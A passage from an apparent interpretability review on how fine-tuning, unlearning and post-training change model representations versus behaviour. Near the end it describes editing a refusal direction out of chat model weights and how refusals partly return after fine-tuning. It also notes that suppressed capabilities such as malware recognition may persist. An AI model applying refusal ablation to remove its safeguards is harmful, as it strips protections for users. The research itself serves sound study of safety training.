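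Researchers who use crosscoders to compare finished models have found that the method sometimes misses real differences and sometimes reports false ones. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders are biased toward shared features. One remedy it tests reserves part of the dictionary for features that must have the same direction in both models, which leaves the rest free to capture differences.

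*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found the opposite error when comparing base models with their chat versions. Many features that seemed unique to the chat model were artifacts of the kind of penalty that Bayazit and colleagues also use. Sometimes the crosscoder split one shared feature into two, one for each model. In other cases the penalty reduced a feature's direction in the base model to zero even though the base model had the feature.

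A simplified case shows how the second artifact arises. Suppose a feature truly contributes an amount c to a checkpoint's activation, and the crosscoder has to choose a contribution r that minimizes

(c − r)² + λr

The best choice is r = c − λ/2, or zero if c is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, the value Bayazit and colleagues used, a contribution of 3 shrinks to 2 and a contribution of 0.8 becomes zero.

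RelIE has the same error. If the direction at one checkpoint is zero, removing the feature changes nothing there, so its share there is zero even if the model was using it. So the preposition feature might have mattered at 4 billion tokens too, although its share there is 0.01. To check, one could fit a new probe for prepositions at that checkpoint, erase the information it finds, and see whether the model makes more agreement errors than after erasing random directions of the same size.

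## Fine-tuning that suppresses a behavior but leaves its representation

Fine-tuning can stop a model from producing some kind of output without penalizing it, just by leaving it out of the new training data. A bilingual model fine-tuned only on English, for example, soon stops writing French. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long the representation lasts after the behavior has gone. Most of their experiments use an artificial language, because its rules are known exactly and each can be tested separately.

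### Deleting half of a grammar

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of random grammars introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol. A rule replaces this symbol with a pair of symbols, more rules replace each of those with a pair, and the last round produces the visible tokens. Every symbol has several rules, and the different pairs that can stand for it are called synonyms. This small grammar has two levels of rules:

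| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| S | P Q | R P |
| T | Q R | Q P |
| P | a b | c a |
| Q | b d | d c |
| R | b a | c d |

With the kept rules, S becomes P Q and then `a b b d`. Using P's other rule gives `c a b d`, which comes from the same hidden symbols. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each sequence has only one possible structure.

Luo and colleagues' main grammar has four levels, with 24 symbols at each level and six rules per symbol. It can generate about 11 trillion sequences of 16 tokens each. They trained a transformer with 12.6 million weights to predict the next token. Then they deleted three of each symbol's six rules and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The loss had no extra term for the deleted rules.

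They tracked three measures during fine-tuning. One was the share of hidden symbols that the model expanded with deleted rules when it generated sequences. This share started at about one half.

For representation, they took a sequence x made with kept rules, replaced one rule with a deleted synonym to get Rx, and compared the activations at the second-to-last token. In the small grammar, this means comparing the third token of `a b b d` with the third token of `c a b d`. They standardized each of the d entries of the activation and computed the average of

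ĥ(x)·ĥ(Rx) / d

This is close to 1 when the model represents the two synonyms the same way. For comparison, replacing the hidden symbol itself with a different one gave the value for inputs that differ in meaning.

To test prediction, they measured the loss on the last token in three sets of sequences. The first used only kept rules, and the second used only deleted rules. The third used kept rules for the symbols directly above the last token and deleted rules everywhere else, as in `c a b d`. After `c a b`, the next token is `d` if the second half expresses Q and `a` if it expresses R. To choose correctly, the model has to recognize that `c a` expresses P and that Q follows P.

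### Fast suppression and slow loss

| Measure | Early in fine-tuning | Orders of magnitude more steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of symbols written with deleted rules | Falls from about 0.5 to near 0 | Near 0 |
| Similarity of deleted and kept synonyms | Near 1 | Falls toward the value for different symbols |
| Loss on sequences with only deleted rules | Rises | Continues to rise |
| Loss on kept endings after deleted rules | Falls to near the lowest possible value | Rises |

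The same pattern appeared in grammars with eight and ten rules per symbol. Generation changed first for the rules that produce visible tokens and last for the rule at the top of the tree, while the representations at different levels all began to change at about the same time.

Luo and colleagues explain the order of suppression by how much each rule's deletion changes the next-token probabilities. If the features are fixed and only a linear readout learns, the first training step changes the model's scores in proportion to the new probabilities minus the old ones. At the bottom level, a token typically has six possible partners before the deletion and three afterwards. The probability of each remaining partner rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and that of each deleted one falls from 1/6 to 0. Higher rules affect a token only through further random choices, which spread the change over more tokens and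 make it smaller. For a rule at level ℓ, with k rules kept per symbol, this predicts a suppression time proportional to

k^(ℓ/2)

With three rules kept, suppression should take about 1.7 times longer at each level than at the one below, or 5.2 times longer at the top than at the bottom. The measured times fit this formula. But when Luo and colleagues trained a linear approximation of the model around its original weights, it matched the full model's timing only at the bottom level and was too slow at the others. The explanation is therefore convincing only for the bottom level, and they call the formula's agreement with the measured times at higher levels an open problem.

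### Why the learning rate affects the two times differently

The learning rate η sets the size of each weight update. The optimizer used here, Adam, rescales updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, however large or small the gradient is. If a weight keeps moving in the same direction, it has moved ηt after t steps. If the direction is random, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

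D/η for steady movement, and (D/η)² for random movement

Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change three times faster and a change caused by accumulated random noise nine times faster. Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The time until the model stopped generating deleted rules scaled with 1/η, and the time until its representations of those rules changed scaled with 1/η². This fits their hypothesis that the fine-tuning data consistently train the model not to generate deleted rules but have no consistent effect on how it represents them. The representations would then degrade because each batch is a random sample, which adds noise to the updates that accumulates over training.

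Alternatively, the loss may slowly destroy the representations by continuing to push down the probability of deleted rules. One experiment tested this by dropping a token from the loss once its score was more than 8 below the highest score. The rate of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but the representations changed on the same schedule as before.

They also added a pull toward the original weights. The pull didn't delay suppression, but when it was strong enough, it preserved the representations for the whole run. This shows that the representations degrade because the weights drift, but it doesn't show that the drift is random, since a pull would also restrain a steady drift. The scaling with 1/η² is better evidence of randomness.

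The two formulas also imply that the ratio of the slow time to the fast time grows as 1/η. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing the behavior takes ten times as many steps, and losing its representation takes a hundred times as many. A developer who fine-tunes at a low learning rate and stops when the behavior disappears is therefore especially likely to leave its representation in place.

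### Use depends on the output

Between the two times, the model almost never wrote `c a` for P but still predicted the correct token after reading it. This is stronger evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because the later layers had to use the hidden symbol to make that prediction. The model therefore still used its representation of deleted rules to predict what comes next, though no longer to choose between synonyms.

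The fine-tuned model could still interpret deleted rules while generating. In another test, Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, and let it write the second half. Nearly every rule inside the second half was a kept one. In most cases the second half also fitted the first, so the model had identified the symbol that the first half expressed and used it to decide what to write. Much later in fine-tuning, the halves often stopped fitting together, and almost all of these mismatches occurred when the first half contained deleted rules.

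After safety training, a model that no longer writes malware might still use its representation of malware to recognize malware in a user's code.

These experiments changed the input rather than the activations, so they show that the predictions depended on the hidden symbol, but not that the model used the encoding that a probe reads. One could test this by editing the activations at the end of the first half to encode Q instead of P, then checking whether the model's prediction after `b` changes from `d` to `a`.

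### A probe fitted on kept rules and tested on deleted ones

Luo and colleagues also fitted linear probes that predict a hidden symbol from the activation at the last token that symbol produces. They fitted new probes at every checkpoint, but only on sequences made with kept rules, and tested them on sequences in which the probed symbol used a deleted rule. In the small grammar, a probe for P would be trained on cases where P produces `a b` and tested on cases where it produces `c a`. These probes are retrained across checkpoints but applied unchanged to a new kind of input, like the bracket-depth probes that Sharma and colleagues tested on deeper strings.

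The probe was not trained on the deleted pairs, so it can't have memorized which symbol each one stands for. It can only classify them accurately if the model encodes both synonyms in the same way. Accuracy stayed high long after suppression and then declined on the 1/η² schedule.

The decline is harder to interpret because, as with a frozen probe, the deleted synonym may only have moved to a separate direction. The similarity measure has the same limitation. The rising prediction loss shows that the model could no longer use the deleted rules properly, but not that it had lost the information.

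Relearning speed gives some further evidence of real loss in the representation. When Luo and colleagues resumed training on the full grammar soon after suppression, the model relearned the rules above the bottom level much faster than a randomly initialized model learned them. After the slow change, only the top level kept this advantage. This result comes from a single run, and relearning speed also depends on the strength of the suppression. Relearning had already begun to slow while the probe was still nearly perfect, because the model had to undo a stronger suppression.

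### French after English-only fine-tuning

To study this in natural language, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter transformer on documents whose sentences switched randomly between English and French, using machine translation to produce the second version of each sentence. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French. Its activations for coherent French sentences became much more similar to those for the same sentences with their words shuffled, but only after about step 100. This later change suggests that the model was losing the ability to represent what French sentences mean.

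The model's English predictions also continued to depend on French early in fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues compared the loss on an English sentence when it followed the French text that actually preceded it and when it followed unrelated French sentences. Before step 100, the relevant French text helped as much as relevant English text did. By the end of fine-tuning, it helped almost as little as it did in a model trained only on English. The model could also relearn French quickly before step 100, but only slowly after step 1,000. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which share less structure than English and French.

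The gap between the two changes is much smaller here than in the grammar, and each result comes from a single fine-tuning run per language. Luo and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate in this experiment, so it supports the order of events but not the random-drift explanation. In released language models, post-training can also change how later layers read stored information. Luo and colleagues report a similar separation in these models only in "limited cases", after fine-tuning two Qwen coding models on a single formatting style.

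### A feature hidden behind a threshold

The grammar experiments show that a representation can outlast a behavior, but they don't identify the computation that keeps the representation from affecting the output. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) traced that computation in a network small enough to follow completely. An encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the features from them. Each feature is present 10% of the time, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. In the main experiment, features A and B point in opposite directions along the same line.

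The researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to keep its output for B near zero. That output is max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a bias. Suppose a B of strength m gives z = 0.5m − 0.6. Then z is negative for every m up to 1, so the output is zero, although z still rises with m. If we change the bias back to −0.1, the output becomes positive whenever m is above 0.2.

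In 100 trained networks, suppression reduced the AUROC of B's output to 0.505. Restoring only the bias saved from an earlier checkpoint raised it to 0.815. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the output then detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. The recovery was partial because training had also changed the decoder's weights and other features interfered with B. The experiment shows that a single number in the readout can hide much of a feature that is still present. It doesn't test whether the representation survives suppression, because the researchers had frozen the encoder.

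The output can grow without the feature returning. Samanta and colleagues also replaced max(0, z) with |z|, which made the output for B large again. But in the example, an A of strength m gives z = −0.5m − 0.6, so the output is 0.6 + 0.5m for A and 0.6 − 0.5m for B. The output is therefore larger for A than for B, and its AUROC was 0.159. A test that used only inputs containing B would have counted this as a recovery.

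When the encoder could also learn, restoring the bias no longer worked. To find out why, they continued training the suppressed networks in several ways. They then fitted a linear probe for B, and a more flexible probe made of decision trees:

| Further training | Length of B's encoder vector | Linear probe AUROC | Tree probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present in inputs | 0.003 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
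| Other 15 outputs, B absent from inputs | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs nearly eliminated B's vector, even though B's own output had no effect on the loss. B is independent of the other features but shares the four numbers with them, so it only adds errors to their reconstructions, and shortening its vector reduces those errors. The tree probe could still detect B after the linear probe had fallen to chance, but a small amount of noise reduced the tree probe to chance too.

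These results suggest that the random drift explanation has limits. In the fine-tuning by Luo and colleagues, deleted rules never appeared in the data, much as B was absent from the inputs in the third row. B's vector received no gradient in that row, and the linear probe got worse only because the vectors of other features moved. If a suppressed feature keeps appearing in the training inputs and interferes with other predictions, consistent gradients may remove it sooner than random drift would. Safety training can instead preserve a feature, because training a model to refuse harmful prompts rewards it for continuing to recognize them.

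### Comparing with a model that never had the data

Unlearning methods try to remove what a model learned from particular data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested seven of them on image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. In the main experiment, they made a model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 forget one class, airplanes. They then froze everything except the final layer and fitted a new linear probe for all ten classes. They fitted the same kind of probe on a model trained without airplane images. The table shows accuracies in percent for these models and five of the unlearning methods.

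| Model | Airplanes, model's own output | Airplanes, new probe | Other classes, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Retrained without airplanes | 0 | 45.1 | 98.3 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 46.0 | 98.1 |
| UNSIR | 0 | 54.2 | 23.9 |
| SSD | 0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 74.7 | 97.5 |
| POUR-P | 0 | 83.4 | 98.1 |

The retrained model is the right baseline because unlearning aims to produce the model that would have existed without the data. It was trained without airplane images, so its probe accuracy of 45.1% must have another source. Features learned for other classes, such as birds and trucks, presumably also help separate airplanes. The models also started from weights trained on another image collection, CIFAR-100, which may have contributed. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) likewise found substantial probe accuracy in a model that had never been trained on the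 forgotten data.

POUR-P's 83.4% is 73 points above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, but only the 38 points above the retrained model suggest that something remains from the airplane images. Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows how much unlearning changed it, but not how much it should have changed. An untrained network, the baseline used earlier for pretraining, would be too weak a baseline here because it lacks the features that the model learned from all the other data.

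Reaching the baseline on a probe doesn't show that a method worked. UNSIR came fairly close, but it damaged the representation of every class. SCRUB almost matched the retrained model, but by another measure, its activations for airplanes were much less similar to those of retrained models than retrained models' activations were to each other (0.52 compared with 0.80). Yong and colleagues trained ten models without airplanes to estimate how much such similarities vary by chance, but they list only one retrained value for the probe, so a difference of a few points in the table may be noise.

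Probe accuracy above the baseline doesn't show that a model uses the encoded information either. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five airplane images and counted the passes through these images until accuracy on new airplanes reached 90%. SSD models needed 25 to 35 passes, while the retrained models that reached 90% needed 44 to 48. Amnesiac models never reached 90% in the time allowed, even though a probe on their activations was more accurate than one on the SSD models' activations. Probe accuracy doesn't reliably predict how easily fine-tuning will restore the suppressed output.

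Training the ten reference models took about one GPU-hour in total. Such retraining is feasible for small image classifiers, but not for a large language model if it means repeating pretraining. If the data to be forgotten came from a later fine-tuning stage, a developer could instead repeat that stage from the same base model without that data, and compare probes on the two resulting models.

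## Post-training that changes how stored information is read out

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations. It can make a model's answers better or worse while the information needed for them stays about as decodable as before. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tried to locate such changes by moving activations between base models and their post-trained versions.

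### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with their post-trained versions, on classifying German texts as written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. All the models received the same plain prompt, and each text's score was the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human".

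The sensitivity measure d′ describes how well these scores separate the two kinds of text:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so for normally distributed scores d′ is the distance D used earlier for Duan's monitors.

Suppose two AI-written texts score −1 and −3, and two human-written ones score −2 and −4. All the scores are negative, so the model answers "human" every time. But the AI text scores higher in three of the four AI–human pairs, so AUROC is 0.75 and d′ is √2 × 0.674, or 0.95. If we swapped the labels, d′ would be −0.95. Like AUROC, d′ stays the same when every score shifts equally, so a general preference for one answer can't make it negative. This is useful because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

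The table shows d′ for the answers before and after post-training:

| Model | Chats | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
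| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Individual results depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and only eight comparisons showed a drop with all three versions.

Probes did much better than the answers. Two-thirds of the way through the network, their median d′ was 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. However, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chats, so the probes may have detected little more than differences in vocabulary and style. These differences also vary by genre. In the Gemma and Qwen3 models, a probe fitted on newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order. A negative d′ for the answers might therefore come from applying one rule to every genre rather than from inverting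 a general authorship signal.

### Probes at the text and at the answer

The prompt gives a short instruction, then the text, then the question and a cue for the answer. In these models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so information about the text has to reach the answer through the tokens that follow the text. Laubrock fitted probes both to the average activation over the text's tokens and to the activation at the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

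To test whether the encoding had changed, Laubrock fitted a probe on one checkpoint and applied it to the other. The probe was frozen, but Laubrock first standardized each checkpoint's activations using that checkpoint's own averages and spreads. At the text's tokens, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. Most probes for the longer texts had already reached the highest measurable d′, so a moderate change in the encoding might not have lowered their scores. In the chats, which are a better test, the largest loss was 0.16.

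At the last token, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. New probes also did worse there after post-training in four of the six families. On the textbook summaries, their d′ fell by 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.70 in OLMo 3, 0.47 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 in Qwen3. New probes did no worse in OLMo 2, and in Apertus they improved on one set of texts and got worse on another.

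This could count as a change in representation or in readout, depending on where we draw the line between them. The model computes the last token's activation partly from the text's activations, so the last token is part of the text's readout. Weaker decoding at the last token could mean that less of the information still available at the text reaches the later tokens.

### Inserting one checkpoint's activations into another

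Laubrock ran the patching experiments on OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released checkpoints saved right after SFT. On the textbook summaries, most of the change in the models' answers had happened by the end of SFT.

This version of cross-checkpoint patching replaces the recipient checkpoint's residual stream with the donor's after one layer, at selected tokens of the same prompt. The table gives d′ for patching after layer 16 of 32, except that the ranges for OLMo 2 cover all 12 layers tested.

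| Recipient | Donor | No insertion | Donor's activations at the text | Donor's activations after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | Apertus SFT | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus SFT | Apertus base | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 base | OLMo 2 SFT | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | OLMo 2 base | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

In the middle layers of both models, the change in behavior was carried by the activations after the text, with almost none of it carried by those at the text itself. In lower layers, the two models differed. Inserting the SFT model's text activations into the Apertus base model at layers 2 to 12 produced 22% to 46% of the difference between the checkpoints. In OLMo 2, inserting the text activations had no such effect at any layer, but inserting the activations at the instruction before the text did.

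A probe comparison can't show which differences between two checkpoints affect the answers. In Apertus, the activations at the text tokens affected the answers even though probes transferred well there. Patching can detect such an effect without a guess about which direction encodes authorship.

By layer 16, the later tokens already depend on the recipient's own text activations from the layers below, so the result there doesn't mean that the text's activations are unimportant. Inserting the donor's activations at the tokens after the text also transfers all the information they already contain from the text. The test therefore locates the difference at a given layer, but not the computation that produced it.

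### Hybrids and changes of coordinates

With SFT activations inserted after the text, the Apertus base model scored −0.42, well below both unmodified checkpoints. Another hybrid, with only its first layer from the SFT model, scored 0.73, above both. Laubrock warns that a hybrid can score outside the range of the two checkpoints because it has effects of its own, so a figure such as "180% of the difference transferred" doesn't measure how much of the original change an insertion reproduced.

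As a control, Laubrock built the same hybrids for judging factual statements, a task SFT had barely affected. They stayed within 0.08 of the unmodified checkpoints. But d′ was about 1.4 to 1.8 on that task, and a small disturbance reorders texts more easily when d′ is near zero. Laubrock acknowledges that the right control would be a judgment that SFT left unchanged and on which performance was near chance.

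A change of coordinates can also make a hybrid fail. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a and g both turn by θ between checkpoints A and B. Because they turn together, d′ is 4 at both checkpoints. If we insert A's activations into B, d′ becomes 4 cos θ, which is zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond that.

This could explain some of the falls in d′, but it's a poor explanation for the rise from −0.04 to 0.41 when the Apertus SFT model received base activations, because misread activations are unlikely to put texts in the right order. On the chats, where SFT had improved OLMo 2, inserting SFT activations after the text raised the base model from −0.07 to 0.34, close to the SFT model's 0.38. These improvements are the strongest evidence that the inserted activations carried the change.

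Laubrock didn't realign the activations, partly because both checkpoints came from the same pretrained weights. The hybrids' fluent text and their results on factual statements are also evidence against a large, general change of coordinates between the checkpoints. A similarity score between the activations is weaker evidence because it ignores rotations. A more local change is still possible, since the probes transferred poorly at the last token. One could test for it by fitting a realignment on unrelated prompts and repeating the insertions.

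*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses another control in its study of carrying in arithmetic. It inserts a donor checkpoint's activations on a problem with the opposite carry, then subtracts the effect of inserting the same donor's activations on the original problem. Both insertions cross checkpoints, so the subtraction removes the disturbance that crossing causes in both. The experiment found no sign that the carry code had changed, but it used only 15 pairs of problems.

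### Improved answers about negated statements

Laubrock also asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. New probes at the last token separated true from false statements perfectly or almost perfectly before and after post-training. But the models' own answers had a d′ of 0.80 in the OLMo 2 base model and −0.88 in the Apertus base model. SFT raised d′ to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest measurable value, in Apertus.

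Patching showed that SFT changed more than the readout in OLMo 2, although the probe results suggest that only the readout changed. Inserting the SFT model's activations into the base model at the statement alone, after layer 12, produced 82% of the improvement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so SFT must have changed how OLMo 2 encodes negated statements in general. The base model's later layers could already use the new encoding. In Apertus, the same insertion produced at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the improvement came from the activations after the statement.

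Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles to test whether training data can change the readout directly. On the separate newspaper segments, d′ was 2.18 after training with correct labels and −0.06 after training with random labels. On the chats, the model trained with correct news labels had a d′ of −0.58, which fits the earlier finding that news probes rank chats in the wrong order.

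Probes at the text's tokens transferred almost perfectly after this training. On the newspaper segments, frozen probes at the last token lost 2.09 in d′ after training with correct labels and 0.86 after training with random ones, even though the random labels hardly changed the answers. A frozen probe's loss at the last token therefore doesn't reliably show how much the behavior changed. The experiment also doesn't explain the original decline, because the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

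### Where other fine-tuned behaviors are stored

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks with LoRA, then had each base model answer using the fine-tuned model's KV cache for the prompt. The cache holds the keys and values through which later tokens attend to earlier ones, so this swapped the information from the prompt tokens at every layer at once.

Answering in German and refusing harmless requests mostly transferred to the base model, while skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly didn't. For several behaviors, much of the effect came from the system prompt and chat template, whose tokens were the same in every training example. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models relied less on their own cache, so these locations may be partly specific to light fine-tuning.

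Post-training can also strengthen components that already exist. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) copied the outputs of one group of attention heads from fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which then kept track of objects as well as the fine-tuned models did. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version and found that post-training barely changed how the model retrieves answers but more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest heads that carry a stated opinion.

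### A steering edit that outlasts its effect

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, removed a refusal direction d from the weights of five chat models. For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the full edit is

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

The edited matrix can't write anything along d. The researchers applied this full edit to three Llama models and partial edits to Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary instructions, and they estimate that about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

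| Models | Average refusal rate on harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Edited | 0.06 |
| Edited, then SFT | 0.61 |
| Edited, then RLHF | 0.07 |
| Original, then SFT | 0.94 |

Glass and colleagues report that the edit lost 69% of its effect under SFT, averaged over the models. But some effect remained, since the edited models refused 33 percentage points less often than unedited models with the same fine-tuning (last row). Even SOLAR did not recover completely. Its refusal rate rose from 0.04 after the edit to 0.62, slightly above the original 0.60, but fine-tuning raised the unedited SOLAR's rate to 0.79.

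Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run, including similar runs with an edit for shorter answers. An earlier workshop abstract, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, concludes that fine-tuning "develops alternate pathways". The full paper also argues that the recovery must come from other pathways, but acknowledges that the researchers traced none and didn't test whether d still controls refusals.

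The weight measurements don't establish this conclusion. Let r = dᵀW, so that the matrix writes r·z along d when its input is z. Suppose r has length 1, harmful and harmless prompts differ in z along a unit vector δ, and r·δ = 0.02. The edit sets r to zero. If fine-tuning then changes r to 0.02δ, r·δ is 0.02 again, which fully restores the original difference between the prompts along d. But the new r is only 2% as long as the original, and fine-tuning has reversed only 0.04% of the edit.

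This case is extreme, because a real refusal-writing matrix is probably better aligned with δ, and restoring its effect would take a larger change. Still, a small change in the right direction could restore part of the signal. In the refusal runs with SFT, the weight changes were about 2.5 times as large along d as along random directions. Changes in earlier layers could also alter z, and later layers could become more sensitive to any signal that remains after a partial edit.

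Even if refusals now depend on other directions, fine-tuning may not have created those directions. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that, in four model families, the backup components recruited during ablation in chat models were already present in the pretrained versions. The edited models rarely refused before fine-tuning, so existing backups evidently weren't enough, but training could have strengthened them.

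A direct test would be to remove d from the fine-tuned model's residual stream at every layer. If refusals dropped again, they would still depend on the old direction. If they persisted, one could estimate the current refusal direction and remove that instead. Running the same tests on a model fine-tuned without the edit would show whether SFT alone changes the refusal direction.

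## An in-context binding probe through pretraining and reinforcement learning

Ravulapalli and Chadha used frozen probes, retrained probes and steering on a single task throughout pretraining and post-training. Their interest came from coding agents. In a collection of attempts to fix software repositories, 27% of the failures were cases where the agent opened a file that needed a change but never edited it. Such an agent might know what to do without doing it, though they don't claim that their experiments explain those failures. They studied a much simpler case, where a model must look up a pairing it has just read.

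### The binding task

A prompt might list six pairs, such as `lamp: polish`, `gate: measure` and `drum: label`, followed by a block of random tokens and then "The task for gate is:". The model is correct if "measure" gets the highest score (logit) among 25 possible task words. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't have memorized them.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) had used this task on finished models. With eight pairs, Pythia-1.4B answered only 26% of prompts correctly, but a linear probe at the last token found the right word on 64% of the model's errors.

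*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model marks each entity and its attribute with a shared internal label, called a binding ID, and answers a query by retrieving the attribute whose label matches the entity's. If so, a probe at the last token reads the result of that retrieval, and the probe can fail even if the earlier tokens still store the pairs correctly.

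The baseline for K pairs is again 1/K, the accuracy of a probe that detects the listed words but ignores the query. This can be slightly too low when we count only the model's errors. Suppose there are six pairs and the model always answers with the last word listed. Its errors are then the prompts that ask about the other five, so a probe that always picks the first word is right on a fifth of them rather than a sixth. A stricter control changes only the entity in the query. In Ravulapalli and colleagues' test of Pythia-1.4B, the probe followed the query 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a probe that ignores it.

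### Frozen and retrained probes during reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Ravulapalli and Chadha used public checkpoints of an Olmo 3 7B model trained on code. On these checkpoints, as mentioned earlier, accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for the refitted one.

The gap shows that the old probe fits the later activations less well than a new one does, but a translation could cause it as well as a rotation. In a probe with 25 classes, a translation changes which words win. The probe computes a score for each word c and picks the highest:

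w_c·h + b_c

If training adds the same vector t to every activation, the score for word c changes by w_c·t. This amount differs between words, so the probe starts to choose some of them too often.

Reinforcement learning can produce changes of this kind. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed a fixed set of features over 13 checkpoints and found that their average strength changed gradually, mostly in about ten features and in late layers. To test whether a shift explains the gap in the binding task, one could keep the old directions w_c and refit only the 25 constants b_c. If accuracy returned to about 0.792, no rotation would be needed to explain the gap. Realignment could similarly test whether a rotation explains it.

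The retrained probe's drop may not reflect lost information, and a second series of probes on the same training run raises some doubt about whether the drop is real. In that series, which used ten pairs per prompt, the model's accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps, but the retrained probe showed no trend.

The two series differ in their number of checkpoints and perhaps in other ways. The second has five checkpoints with 300 prompts each. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't state how many pairs the prompts in the first series contained, but its number of checkpoints can be inferred from the p-value of 0.0004 they report for the frozen probe. A decline at every step across n checkpoints has an exact two-sided p-value of 2/n!, which rounds to 0.0004 when n is 7, so the first series had seven checkpoints.

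Five checkpoints are too few to detect most declines. Even a fall at every step gives p = 0.017, and if two neighboring checkpoints are out of order, p rises to 0.083. The test could easily have missed a drop in the second series like the one in the first, so the second series is weak evidence that the model kept encoding the pairs while its answers got worse. The fall in the model's accuracy is only about two standard errors if the prompts at the two checkpoints were independent.

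Steering toward the probe's answer recovered some of the lost accuracy, so the later layers could still respond when steered toward the right word. This doesn't explain why the model produced that word less often without steering.

Task performance and probe accuracy sometimes improve together in post-training. During supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B's errors fell from 194 to 58 per 400 prompts, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Later stages changed both only slightly.

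### Repairing errors during pretraining

Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted new probes at a middle layer of each Pythia checkpoint, using prompts with six pairs. Probe accuracy rose during pretraining in the models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, ending between 0.65 and 0.71. It stayed near the baseline of 0.167 in the two smallest models.

They then used probes to steer the model. When the probe's word differed from the model's, they pushed the activation at the last token away from the model's word and toward the probe's, by half the activation's length. Otherwise they left it unchanged. The method therefore doesn't require the right answer. In Pythia-1.4B, it corrected 1.9% of the errors early in pretraining and 66.8% at the end, when a random push of the same length corrected 7.7%.

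The same steering can make a correct answer wrong if the probe is wrong. At step 8,000, steering lowered the model's overall accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238. At step 143,000, the last checkpoint, it raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753.

In the same family of models, Xun's steering rarely had any effect, and at some early checkpoints it made answers worse. But Xun used one general direction for correctness, while Ravulapalli and Chadha chose a direction for each prompt that points to a particular word, and steered much more strongly. A model may respond to a direction for the word "measure" even if it does not use a general direction for correctness.

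### A better probe or a more responsive model

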